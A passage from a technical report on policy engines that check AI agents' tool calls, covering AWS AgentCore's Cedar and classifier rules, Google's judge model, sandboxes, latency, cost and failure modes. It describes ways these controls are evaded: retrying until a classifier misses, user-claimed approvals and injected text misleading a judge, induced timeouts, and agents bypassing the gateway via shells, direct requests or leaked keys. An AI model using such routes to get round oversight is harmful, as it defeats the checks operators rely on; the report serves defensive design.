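| Message | Category | Score | Above 0.7? | Decision |
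|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about using a knife for a murder | Violence | 1.0 | Yes | Deny |
| A request for help with hacking a bank | Violence | 0.6 | No | Allow |
| The same request | Misconduct | 0.8 | Yes | Deny |

The policy engine compares the score with the threshold deterministically, and a matching forbid always overrides a permit, but the score itself is a model's output. Despite the name `confidenceScore`, AWS defines the score for harmful content and prompt attacks as the severity of the content, not the classifier's certainty. A threshold of 0.7 therefore sets a severity level rather than requiring the classifier to be 70% sure.

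The same text can score differently between attempts. Jinno sent a gateway the same violent threat in Japanese four times, with a threshold of 0.2, and the rule blocked it three times. Jinno suspects that the score moved above and below the threshold, and had found in earlier tests that Japanese text tends to score lower than English. AWS promises "consistent, deterministic enforcement" for actions that pass through the gateway, but a rule with a guardrail condition is deterministic only for a given score.

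This matters most when someone can try again. If a rule blocks a message with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − qⁿ. With q = 0.75 and four attempts, that is about 68%. Four trials are far too few to establish that q is 0.75, but the contrast with an ordinary rule holds for any q below 1. A $500 cap on refunds blocks a $900 request every time, even if the agent repeats it a thousand times.

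### Choosing a threshold

When Jinno created a rule without specifying a threshold, AWS's command-line tool filled in 0.2. The defaults are 0.2 for harmful content and sensitive information and 0.4 for prompt attacks. AWS recommends running a new guardrail rule in log-only mode for days or weeks and comparing the scores from real traffic with messages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

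Suppose the retailer labels 1,000 logged messages and finds 50 attacks:

| Threshold | Scores blocked | Attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 36 of 50 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 | 45 of 50 | 45 |

Lowering the threshold catches nine more attacks and blocks 36 more harmless messages. Recall (the share of attacks caught) rises from 72% to 90%, while precision (the share of blocked messages that are attacks) falls from 80% to 50%. In this invented example, the better threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with blocking a customer's harmless message.

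Because there are only six possible scores, most changes to a threshold have no effect. AWS's walkthrough starts at 0.7 and, after the trial, enforces the rule at 0.65. Both numbers lie between 0.6 and 0.8, so the two rules block the same messages. An administrator who wants a stricter rule has to set the threshold below 0.6.

Cedar Analysis can't help with this choice, because a proof about the rule doesn't show which messages will score 0.8. AWS and Jinno both create their guardrail rules with the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which, judging by its name, accepts a rule whatever the analysis finds.

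### Checking what comes back

A classifier can also screen a tool's or agent's output. AgentCore has a third kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, which withholds a response if the classifier scores it too high. Jinno used one to stop an agent's replies from revealing email addresses, and it worked.

This rule runs after the action has happened. If the refund tool's confirmation contains the customer's email address, the agent receives an error even though the customer has the money, and it may request the refund again. This kind of rule is better suited to tools that look things up than to tools that make payments.

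It also interferes with streaming, in which a model sends its answer piece by piece, because AgentCore can't judge an answer until it has the complete answer. In Jinno's tests, one model's streamed answer arrived all at once after about ten seconds, and two other setups returned errors. The interference continued even after Jinno deleted the rule. Switching the engine to log-only mode or replacing it restored normal streaming, so Jinno advises trying out these rules on a separate engine.

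### Other classifiers

A company can use another vendor's checks in place of AWS's classifiers. Gibson (2026) reports in *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that the security company Check Point connected its checks to AgentCore in December 2026 through third-party guardrails, a new and now generally available feature of AgentCore Policy. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) lists four checks, for prompt attacks, moderated content, personal information and unknown links. The link check would be useful against an injection that gets an agent to send customers a link to an attacker's website. A Cedar rule can hold a list of known sites, but it can't pick out the links in a paragraph of text.

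AWS is also testing classifiers that consider earlier messages. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) describes two, one for prompt attacks and one for security threats. The application supplies its system prompt and the earlier turns, and the service selects the parts relevant to the current request. If the security check finds a threat before a tool call, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or log it. Because the application's own code chooses the response, this check is not separate from the agent's code, as a rule at the gateway would be.

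### Google's judge model

Google's version, semantic governance policies, has been in preview since November 2026. It works through Agent Gateway, Google's counterpart to the AgentCore gateway. Google's policy engine checks a call after the agent's model proposes it but before the agent receives the proposal, which is earlier than AgentCore, where the check happens on the call's way to the tool.

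According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the judge model receives the user's prompt, the conversation so far, the list of tools, the proposed call and the company's rules. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message, so the agent never gets a call to carry out.

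Google's judge interprets the plain-English rules again for every call, whereas AWS's authoring service translates a rule into Cedar once. With Google's approach, the company doesn't need to translate its rules, but it has no fixed formal rule to inspect.

In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Pogorelec (2026) describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The team's one rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to example.com addresses.

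| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Allow | Passes both checks |
| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | Breaks the rule |
| Delete drafts in the Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user didn't ask for it |

A Cedar rule could handle part of this. It could restrict all the agent's email to example.com, but then the agent couldn't write to an investor about anything, because Cedar can't detect quarterly results in an email. It could forbid deletions, but then the team couldn't ask the agent to clear out old drafts. The judge can block the deletion prompted by the hidden text and still allow one the user requests.

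The rule applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". A Cedar rule needs no such clause, because its evaluation doesn't involve the user's reasons for wanting an exception. A judge reads those reasons along with the rest of the conversation, so the rule's author has to anticipate them and rule them out.

### What counts as evidence

The judge's verdict also depends on which statements in the conversation it accepts as true. Google Cloud's *Best practices* gives the example of a marketing agent that must not start a campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge denies the call if the user only asks for the campaign, but allows it if the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, because it treats the approval as documented. Google presents this as correct behaviour, but the only evidence of the approval is the user's own statement,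 so a user who invented it would get the same verdict.

The approval rule for share sales described earlier is stronger, because it requires a matching result from an approval tool. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a research system whose rules are programs in the proof language Lean, is even stricter. It checks each call against a snapshot of the company's records and a journal of earlier events, and it doesn't accept text in a tool's output as evidence. In its retail example, the system blocks a call until the customer confirms it on a trusted screen outside the chat. The agent can then retry the call, and the system allows it once.

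A judge may also lack facts that a rule depends on. For example, it can apply a rule about the period before an earnings release only if it has the release date. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google whom Pogorelec quotes, advises putting such facts in the agent's system instructions. Someone then has to keep the date in those instructions current, whereas a Cedar rule can compare a fixed date with the engine's clock.

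An attacker may also write some of what the judge reads. The arguments of a proposed call can contain text copied from a malicious email, and the conversation history can include documents that the agent has retrieved. An attacker could use this text to mislead the judge, for instance by stating that the user has already approved a deletion. Misleading both the agent and the judge is probably harder than misleading the agent alone, especially as the judge compares the call with the user's original prompt. But the judge has the same weakness as the agent, since both can fail to keep instructions separate from data.

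### Writing and testing rules for a judge

Google's advice on writing rules makes its judge more like an ordinary policy engine. It recommends stating exact limits and using the tool's own parameter names. One of its good examples allows cloud servers only in two regions, denies two machine types, and limits rentals to 72 hours. Its bad examples include bans on servers that are "too expensive" and on refunds to "angry shoppers" outside business hours.

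A Cedar rule could express the good example exactly, with two set tests and a comparison. Using a judge instead saves someone from writing Cedar but causes occasional errors. A judge is more useful where the limit is precise but the facts need interpretation, as with "unreleased quarterly results". It doesn't fix vague rules, since a person reading "too expensive" would also have to guess.

Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary and recommends reviewing them in dry run mode before enforcing them. In this mode, the engine logs each verdict and the judge's reasons but blocks nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. Administrators can also turn off the user-intent check, which is on by default, and keep only the company's rules.

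A trial like this gives weaker assurance than a log-only trial of Cedar rules. A judge's verdict on the same call can vary because its output is sampled, so a trial can only estimate an error rate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 verdicts and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The trial makes a rate much above 0.3% unlikely, but an agent fleet making 100,000 calls a day could still get up to 300 wrong verdicts.

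The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses. According to Google's troubleshooting guide, a streamed model call produces either no verdict or an error, and developers should turn streaming off. Many chat applications stream their answers to spare users a wait, and a developer who turns streaming back on for that reason could remove the check without noticing.

### Logic, heuristics and a model on one policy

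*ToolGuardian* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it implements the same kind of security policy in three ways. The first uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out what follows from facts and rules. The second uses heuristics, and the third uses a language model. The system applies all three when it vets a tool and when an agent uses one.

*ToolGuardian* calls the language model's results encouraging, partly because it was an open-source reasoning model not chosen for maximum capability. But the conditions were favourable. The model received facts about each tool in a standard form rather than raw code, along with explicit guidance on the policy and a fixed format for its answer. Google's judge has to find the relevant facts in a free-form conversation, which is a large part of its job, so the good results in *ToolGuardian* don't carry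 over to it.

The logic rules always give the same answer for the same input, but *ToolGuardian* distinguishes this from correctness. Its checks increase confidence that the rules match the intended policy on the test cases, but they do not show that the policy is complete for every tool or workflow. The paper recommends further tests, including scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the other tests detect the error. Agreement between the three versions would not show that the policy is complete either, because a danger left out of the policy is missing from all three.

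The versions also differ in token use. Once specified, the logic rules and heuristics use no model tokens, while the language model uses them at every decision. Google's judge does too, and it used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund in a sample log. *ToolGuardian* concludes that models can help to interpret a policy, but that the policy should remain explicit and open to testing and audit.

### Limiting the harm of a wrong verdict

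A company can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by letting the model block calls but never approve them. If the model misses an injected refund request, the $500 cap still applies. Google's judge works this way because it doesn't override other access controls. A guardrail condition in a forbid rule works this way too.

The protection depends on keeping the ordinary permit rules narrow. Jinno's test gateway has a permit rule that allows everything and forbid rules that block violent messages, which is reasonable for a demonstration. On a retailer's gateway, the same rules would leave the classifier as the only control on refunds. A permit rule that applied whenever a message had a low prompt-attack score would have a similar flaw, because any attack the classifier missed would gain access to the tool.

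The drawback of this arrangement is wrongful refusals. If a judge wrongly denies 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, about 18% of 20-call tasks will have at least one call denied. Google lets administrators attach a written rule to a single tool, so a company can limit such rules to the tools that need them, such as outgoing email. The user-intent check is harder to limit, because turning it off disables it for every request that the gateway sends to the judge through the same connection.

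## Delay, capacity and failure of the policy engine

A check at the gateway makes the agent wait. When John's agent requests a $200 refund, the refund tool starts only after the gateway has verified John's token, gathered the facts used in the rules and received a decision. Evaluating ordinary Cedar rules should take very little of this time. The other steps depend on networks, stored records or models, and can take much longer.

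### Where the time goes

| Part of the check | Which calls it affects | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Network trip through the gateway | All | None from AWS |
| Verifying the caller's identity | All on gateways with authentication | None from AWS |
| Customer's interceptor | Those on gateways that have one | Depends on the customer's code |
| Evaluating Cedar rules | All | 4 to 11 microseconds in a 2024 benchmark |
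| Evaluating temporal policies | Those that need the session's history | None from AWS, but customers can see their own |
| Classifying text | Those covered by a guardrail condition | None from AWS |

AWS describes its guardrail checks as working in real time, and its security blog says Cedar's bounded execution time lets agents get decisions without disrupting the user's experience. Neither these descriptions nor AWS's quota tables and price list give the delay in milliseconds or commit AWS to a maximum.

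A customer can measure some of the delay. AWS's *Setting up CloudWatch metrics and alarms* covers metrics for the gateway's total time and for `TargetExecutionTime`, the part spent running the tool. Subtracting the average `TargetExecutionTime` from the average total time gives a rough figure for all the delay the gateway adds, including any from an interceptor or classifier. This figure excludes the trip from the agent to the gateway, because timing starts when the gateway receives the request.

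For temporal policies, AWS records the milliseconds spent on each evaluation in a separate metric, `TemporalLatency`. The trace of a request includes the same figure if the customer has turned tracing on. To measure the time a classifier adds, an administrator can compare the gateway's latency before and after adding a guardrail rule.

The policy decision also seems to involve a request between two AWS services. A trace that Jinno published in December 2025 shows the gateway calling the policy service for a filtered list of tools, and records the call's duration and HTTP status code. If tool calls work the same way, each check includes a short network delay inside AWS that a benchmark of Cedar alone would not measure.

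### Why Cedar is fast

The engine evaluates the rule for John with five comparisons: the type of principal, the tool, the gateway, the username and the amount. Because Cedar has no general loops, evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the rules and the data they read. Cutler and colleagues note one exception: comparing two sets can take quadratic time. A rule that checks 50 product types against three excluded ones might need 150 comparisons, and doubling both lists would quadruple that number.

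Their 2024 paper compared Cedar with two other open-source authorization languages, OpenFGA and Rego. The researchers wrote the same permissions in all three languages for three sample applications, which resembled Google Drive, GitHub and a to-do list. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data and 500 requests for each set, or 100,000 requests in total, and confirmed that the three engines gave the same answers. These are the results for the application modelled on Google Drive, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

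| Engine | Median, small data set | Median, large data set | 99th percentile, small | 99th percentile, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

The small data set had five each of users, groups, documents and folders, and the large one had 50 of each. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 per cent of requests finished. Across the three applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, measured by median time.

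Most of the paper's authors worked at AWS, and the tests suited Cedar in some respects. OpenFGA's developers told them that the in-memory storage used in the tests was mainly for debugging and not optimized. The tested applications also relied on nested groups and folders, which Cedar handles directly and Rego doesn't. Rego scaled much better when the application worked out the nesting in advance.

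For AgentCore, Cedar's own times matter more than the comparison. The researchers kept all rules and data in memory and did not count the time to load them or handle web requests. They tested Cedar 3.0.1, so the results do not describe AgentCore's current speed. But even if evaluation took 100 times as long as in the benchmark, it would add about a millisecond to a call.

A large number of rules could slow evaluation, though Cedar can skip rules whose scope doesn't fit the request. In a version of the tests with a separate rule for each permission, skipping rules made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. This method works best when rules name a particular user or resource. The AgentCore rules shown so far mostly name a gateway and a tool, so it might skip few rules on a busy gateway. The quotas on rules limit the slowdown this could cause.

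Proofs about rules take longer than decisions. In the same paper, Cedar's tools took an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve each question. AgentCore runs these proofs when someone writes or attaches rules, so tool calls don't wait for them.

### An illustration with 50 calls

Suppose an agent takes five minutes over a task and makes 50 tool calls, one after another. The second and third times below are assumptions, not measurements of AgentCore:

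| Time per check | Total for 50 calls | Addition to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 11 microseconds (Cedar alone) | 0.55 milliseconds | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 milliseconds | 0.25 seconds | 0.08% |
| 300 milliseconds | 15 seconds | 5% |

Few users would notice a quarter of a second spread over five minutes. Fifteen seconds might be acceptable for a background job but annoying in a live chat. If a classifier checks both the arguments and the tool's output, the delay could double to 30 seconds, because the second check can't start until the tool has finished. Making calls in parallel batches of five would cut the original 15 seconds to about three.

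An average can also hide occasional slow checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of being very slow, the chance that at least one of 50 checks is very slow is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. So an operator should look at the 99th percentile as well as the average latency that AWS shows on its CloudWatch charts.

### Capacity

Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reported at the preview's launch in December 2025 that Policy could process thousands of requests per second. The default quota for each customer is much lower. According to AWS, it is 200 tool calls and tool-list requests per second, both for each gateway and for the whole account in a region. Adding a second gateway in the same region therefore doesn't increase the total, but AWS can raise the quota on request.

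The agent in the illustration makes one call every six seconds on average, so about 1,200 such agents could run at once before they reached the quota. Fewer could run if a scheduler started them all at the same time and they requested their tool lists together.

The default limit of 5,000 simultaneous connections matters more for slow tools. At 200 calls per second, an account would reach the limit if calls lasted 25 seconds on average. If each call took a minute, it would reach the limit at about 83 calls per second.

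Temporal policies require the gateway to have a workload access token, which AWS uses to link an agent's actions across a session. The operation that issues these tokens has its own default limit of 200 requests per second, so a company that raises its quota for tool calls should check this limit too.

AWS also limits how quickly administrators can change rules. An account can create five rules per second, and AWS doesn't raise this limit, so loading 1,000 rules takes at least 200 seconds. A company replacing all its rules could add the emergency-stop rule first, so the engine doesn't check calls against an incomplete set.

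### Price

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* sets the price of an authorization request at $0.000025. A million tool calls, each with one such request, cost:

| Charge | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|
| Policy check | $25 |
| Gateway call | $5 |
| Total | $30 |

Policy checks and gateway calls add little to the other costs of running an agent. In one AWS example, a customer-support agent handles a million sessions a month, with ten tool calls in each. Hosting the agent costs $6,703 a month, excluding model charges. At the listed prices, ten million policy checks would add $250, and the gateway calls another $50.

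AWS charges separately for guardrail classifiers, depending on which ones a rule uses, and also charges for storing traces. In one AWS example, each recorded step takes up 1 KB and storage costs $0.35 per GB, so a million steps would cost about 35 cents. The first 100 temporal policies in an engine cost nothing extra. Since an engine can hold only 25, no customer can currently exceed the free allowance.

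Drafting rules from plain language costs $0.13 per 1,000 input tokens. In AWS's worked example, the text describes 10,000 tokens, which would cost $1.30, but the calculation uses 20,000 tokens and arrives at $2.60.

By comparison, a million verdicts from Google's judge model would use about 1.9 billion tokens, at the rate in the sample log mentioned earlier.

### When a check fails

If a check fails to produce an answer, the gateway can refuse the call, which engineers call failing closed, or let it through, which they call failing open. AgentCore does not handle every failure in the same way:

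| What goes wrong | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| The gateway's role can't request a decision | The gateway refuses it in enforce mode |
| An ordinary Cedar rule causes an error | Cedar skips the rule, so the call may go through |
| A guardrail rule can't read a field it needs | The gateway refused it in Jinno's test |
| A call has no session ID, and the engine has a temporal policy | It fails with a validation error |
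| Someone has changed the temporal policies since the session began | It fails with error code 409 |
| The gateway's role can't get a workload access token | AWS says only that enforcement "fails" |
| The classifier or history store times out | AWS's list of errors doesn't cover this |
| The rate-limit service is unavailable | The call goes ahead by default |

The second and third rows show that two forbid rules on the same gateway can fail in opposite ways, one by blocking too little and the other by blocking too much. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) confirms that Cedar ignores a rule with an error. Jinno found that a forbid rule with a guardrail condition blocked harmless requests when it covered two model services, one from Amazon and one from Microsoft. AgentCore accepted the rule and applied it correctly to Amazon's service, but refused every request to Microsoft's. Splitting the rule in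 two fixed the problem.

The error message in that test said the guardrail rule could not be evaluated because an attribute was missing, and ended with "Please retry." Retrying would not have helped, because the fault was in the rule. An orchestrator that automatically follows such advice could repeat the call until it reaches its own limit.

A missing field is also different from a slow or unavailable classifier. Jinno's result suggests that AgentCore refuses calls when it can't evaluate a guardrail rule, but the test didn't include a timeout. AWS lists error codes for denied requests (403), throttled requests (429) and internal faults (500), but doesn't explain what happens to a tool call if the engine returns a 429 or 500.

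The documentation on temporal policies has a similar gap. AWS warns that "temporal policy enforcement fails" without permission to get a workload access token. This could mean that the gateway refuses calls or that it stops applying the temporal rules. If a failure made the history look empty, it would act like a new session, resetting the $3,000 budget but not getting around the lookup rule. An administrator can check how the gateway behaves by removing the permission on a test gateway and sending a transfer that the rules should block.

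MuleSoft sells a competing gateway that can send prompts and responses to Amazon's guardrail service. By default, the gateway waits up to five seconds for an answer, and customers can set this limit anywhere from one to 30 seconds. If no answer arrives in time, the gateway rejects the request with error code 503, unless the customer has turned on a setting that lets traffic through unchecked. With that setting on and the default time limit, a task with 50 checked requests would take an extra 250 seconds if every check timed out.

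Suppose a retailer's agents make 100,000 calls a day that need a classifier, and the classifier is unavailable for 0.1% of them. Failing closed would refuse about 100 calls a day, most of them legitimate. Failing open would let these calls through unchecked. If one call in 200 should be blocked, an average of one bad call would get through every two days. But an attacker who could cause timeouts, perhaps by sending very long messages, could choose which calls went unchecked, and this estimate would be far too low.

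Whether to allow or refuse a call that the engine can't check depends on the tool. An unchecked search of the product catalogue is unlikely to do much harm, and refusing it would annoy customers. For a refund, a delay is usually easier to fix than a payment to a thief. If a retailer lets refunds through unchecked, the ordinary $500 cap still limits the loss on each one.

Operators also need to know when checks are failing. AWS's sample alarm uses the `SystemErrors` metric, but the error in the trace of Jinno's permission failure was labelled "user". An alarm based only on system errors might therefore not go off when a gateway refuses every call because of a missing permission.

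## Calls the policy engine does not see

A policy engine can refuse only the calls that reach it. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to pass through the check. A gateway that checks refunds fails this requirement if the agent can issue a refund without going through it, even if the gateway's rules are perfect.

AWS writes that the product "intercepts all agent traffic through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways", which covers only what the agent sends through a gateway. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, describes the gateway as the edge of a box around the agent and writes that no errant prompt, context or memory can bypass a policy there. This is true of calls to the gateway, but whether the agent can also make calls by other routes depends on how the customer sets up its environment.

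If an agent takes 50 actions in a task and 40 go through the gateway, enforcing the rules on all gateway traffic covers 80% of the agent's actions. That figure may overstate the protection, because an attacker whose instructions the agent is following may steer it towards the unchecked routes.

### Which actions AgentCore covers

| Action | Does AgentCore Policy check it? |
|---|---|
| Calling a tool behind the gateway | Yes, wherever the agent runs |
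| Calling a function inside the agent's own program | No |
| Running code or using a web browser | At most the call that starts it, if that call goes through the gateway |
| Sending a web request directly | No |

Every tool call passes through the orchestrator, but the orchestrator doesn't have to forward it to a gateway. Developers often write small tools as functions in the agent's own program. Suppose a developer at the retailer adds a function that gives customers store credit by writing to a database. The model requests it like any other tool, but the orchestrator runs it directly, so the policy engine can't apply a limit.

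The developer could move the function behind the gateway or check calls to it inside the program. Strands Agents, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents, has a handler that turns each tool call into a Cedar request before the tool runs. The request contains the user, the tool's name and the arguments, and can also include facts about the run, such as the hour, the user's role and a count of calls. If the handler can't identify the user, it denies every call.

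This handler works well against a model's mistakes because the model can only propose calls. But it runs in the same program as the agent, so it is less separate from the agent than AWS recommends. A developer can forget to install it, and a tool that runs arbitrary code in that program might be able to interfere with it.

AgentCore also offers a code interpreter, which runs programs the agent writes, and a hosted web browser. AWS's overview of Policy mentions neither, so a customer shouldn't assume that the rules cover them. An administrator can check by having the agent run a harmless program and looking for the call in the gateway's trace. Even if the call is there, the engine has checked only the request to run the program. It doesn't check the files the program opens or the buttons the agent clicks in a browser, because these are not separate tool calls.

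An agent that can run code can usually also contact other services directly. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026) describes Fronteira, a proxy that Alcides Fonseca built to apply deterministic rules to MCP tool calls, as AgentCore's gateway does. Fonseca found that ready-made agent programs read files, browse the internet, operate desktop applications and call web services without using MCP. He concluded that this made the proxy "useless for day-to-day security" in such programs.

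Fonseca's conclusion applies to general-purpose agents such as coding assistants. A customer-service agent has far fewer ways to bypass the check if it has four tools, all behind the gateway, and no shell or browser. The same product's coverage can therefore range from very little to nearly complete, depending on the agent.

An agent hosted outside AWS can still use an AgentCore gateway, which has an ordinary web address. AWS says enforcement doesn't depend on how the agent is implemented. According to AWS's *Create an AgentCore gateway using the API*, the gateway also accepts ordinary HTTP services as targets unless the administrator restricts it to MCP. But AWS doesn't control a laptop or another company's cloud, so a customer who runs an agent there has to block the routes that bypass the gateway.

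### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The retailer can close one route by giving the refund system's key to the gateway but not to the agent. The refund system will then reject any request that the agent sends directly. The agent can still ask for a refund of any size, but only through the gateway, where the $500 cap applies.

This protection works wherever the agent runs, because the refund system enforces it. It fails if the agent can get another copy of the key. Developers often store keys in configuration files or environment variables (settings a program can read when it runs), and an agent with a shell can read both.

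Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, deals with this by giving the agent a placeholder for each API key that the administrator has configured (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). When a request leaves the sandbox, a network gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key. For requests to AWS services, the gateway adds the required signature itself. An agent that prints all its environment variables therefore finds only placeholders for those keys. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox also hides real credentials from agents, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

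A placeholder prevents an agent from leaking a key, but the agent can still misuse the service that the key gives access to, so the retailer also needs a rule about the amount.

Many destinations don't require a key. An agent that has read the retailer's customer list could post it to a public website without one, so the retailer also has to control where the agent can send traffic.

### Blocking other outbound traffic

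AWS says Policy integrates with VPC security groups, which are firewall rules for a customer's private network on AWS. A retailer could put its agent in a network that allows outgoing connections only to the gateway and the model. If the agent's code then attempted a direct request, the firewall rules would block it.

Security groups filter traffic by address and port, so they can't distinguish reading a web page from posting to the same site. OpenShell uses a proxy that can make this distinction. Each sandbox starts with minimal outbound access, and an administrator then allows particular destinations, down to the HTTP method and path. For example, a rule could let a coding agent download files from a code-hosting site but not upload any.

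These lists are short for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent may need access to documentation, software packages and several code repositories. Data could leave through any site that accepts uploads. The proxy can limit how many of these sites the agent can reach, but it may not be able to assess what the agent sends to the ones it allows.

### Enforcing rules where the code runs

A sandbox confines the agent's programs and can check actions that never become calls to a remote tool. OpenShell and Strands Box do this in different ways.

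| Action | AgentCore gateway | OpenShell | Strands Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a local file | Not checked | Checked against a list of paths | Checked, unless the administrator grants the file directly |
| Running a shell command | Not checked | Limits what the process can do | Checked by a shell interpreter |
| Sending a web request directly | Not checked | Checked by a proxy | Checked by a network gateway |
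| Linking an action to earlier ones | Only calls through the gateway | Planned | Across all four checkpoints |

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation announced on 10 November that it had accepted OpenShell, contributed by NVIDIA, into Sandbox, its entry stage for young projects (CNCF, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run in it unmodified, and it controls their access to files, the network and other processes. Its logs record each decision with the destination, the reason and the program that made the request. The program's name lets an investigator tell whether a familiar tool or an unknown script tried to contact a site. AgentCore's gateway doesn't receive this information.

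NVIDIA restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that can stop a process from opening a file even if the user's ordinary permissions allow it. NVIDIA's sample policy lets the agent read system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` but write only to its own working folders and a few other places. OpenShell rejects a policy that makes the whole file system writable. If it loads an invalid policy from disk, it falls back to a restrictive default.

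An administrator also has to choose between `best_effort` and `hard_requirement` for machines where Landlock doesn't work. Judging by the names, only `best_effort` lets the agent run with weaker protection, so a company that relies on file rules should choose `hard_requirement`.

OpenShell's rules have so far used YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and NVIDIA is now adopting Cedar. Besides temporal policies, Raman gives two reasons for adopting it. Cedar is an open industry standard, and comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning a program can always reach an answer. If a coding agent needs access to one more website to finish a job, a comparison could prove that the proposed policy adds that site and nothing else. Raman lists a prover among the planned features.

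Strands Box checks actions at four points: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP tools and the network gateway. The operating system confines the agent so that it can act only through these points. At each one, the Dogwood engine blocks any action that no rule permits. All four write to the same history, so a rule can connect actions of different kinds. In Zorz's example, a rule blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file in a customer-data folder, whether it read the file with a shell command or a Python script. An AgentCore gateway couldn't enforce this rule, because neither way of reading the file would appear in its history.

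In AWS's walkthrough, an agent that handles technical incidents can post to the messaging service Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt fails with an error that names the rule, which gives the agent a reason to wait. AgentCore's message for a default denial doesn't include such a reason.

In Strands Box, an administrator can use a configuration file, `box.toml`, to give the agent direct access to certain files. The operating system limits the agent to those files, but reads and writes don't reach the policy engine or the history. If an administrator grants access to the customer-data folder this way, reading it records no event, so the rule about web requests never takes effect. Zorz advises against granting direct access to a file that a rule needs to cover.

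The design also adds a lot of code that must work correctly. Brooker, whom Zorz quotes, acknowledges that a bug in the interpreters or network components could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and has tested it extensively. Strands Box is still a developer preview. It runs only on Macs with Apple chips, though AWS plans to support Linux, so for now it suits a programmer's coding assistant better than a retailer's agent on a cloud server.

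A more restrictive approach is to have the agent write scripts in a language that can't perform unchecked operations. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* describes Rex, an AWS runtime for scripts written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. A script can open a file only through Rex, which checks each operation against a Cedar policy. A script that only needs to read a log can therefore run without permission to delete it. However, the agent has to write Rhai and can't simply run existing Python programs or shell commands.

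The sandbox's protection also depends on what the customer puts in it. The Strands Agents documentation describes running the whole agent in a sandbox, or keeping the agent outside and using the sandbox only to run code. Strands Agents' own sandbox feature uses the second arrangement, which protects the agent's main process from the code it runs. But a custom function in the main process, such as the store-credit tool, is outside the sandbox and needs a separate check.

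Sandbox rules can also interrupt legitimate work. *The layer the agent cannot reach* reports a false-positive rate of 23% in one group of agents whose controls judged commands by their form instead of their effects. This is a single case, but it is consistent with how hard it is to write text patterns for shell commands. Rules about the files and network connections a command uses avoid part of the problem.

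### Problems with calls that do pass through

Even when a call goes through the gateway, the engine checks only the request, not what the tool does afterwards. Suppose the developer of the retailer's `check_refund_eligibility` tool later changes it to issue the refund automatically if the customer qualifies. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the rule that allowed a lookup now allows a payment. The cap on the refund tool doesn't apply, because the agent never calls that tool.

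This is most likely with tools from other companies, which can change without the retailer's knowledge. The retailer can limit each tool to the access it needs. If the eligibility checker has read-only access to the order database and no access to the payment system, a change to its code can't produce a refund. The retailer should also review a rule whenever the tool it covers changes.

Data can also leave through a permitted call. An agent may need to email suppliers, and an email can contain anything the agent has read, including another customer's address. A search query or a refund note can carry the same information. Recipient limits, classifiers and temporal rules, all described earlier, can reduce this risk.

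Fonseca designed Fronteira partly for this problem. An agent reaches all its MCP servers through the proxy, so the proxy can track information from one server to another. This lets it stop a prompt injection that reads private data with one tool and sends it out with another. The proxy loses track of the data if the agent saves it to a local file and sends it by a route outside the proxy. A gateway's history has the same limitation.

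Chains of agents create a different gap, because each agent may identify itself instead of the person who made the original request. Suppose John may refund up to $500 and a manager, Priya, may refund up to $5,000. Both use assistants that pass refund work to a shared refunds agent. If the refunds agent calls the gateway with its own token, the engine can't distinguish John's requests from Priya's. The retailer has to let that agent refund up to $5,000 so that Priya can do her job, which lets John refund that much too.

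Adding the user's name as an argument wouldn't solve this, because a model writes the arguments. Each agent in the chain has to pass on proof of the user's identity that no model can alter. HKU SPACE AI Hub's design for the insurance agent carries such proof beyond the gateway, so that the database's own limits on rows and columns still apply to the right user.

A company with several agents would have to build this for every link in the chain. Greenlight doesn't yet offer it ready-made, since AWS has only announced plans to support multi-agent systems, Pogorelec reports.

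### Gaps caused by configuration

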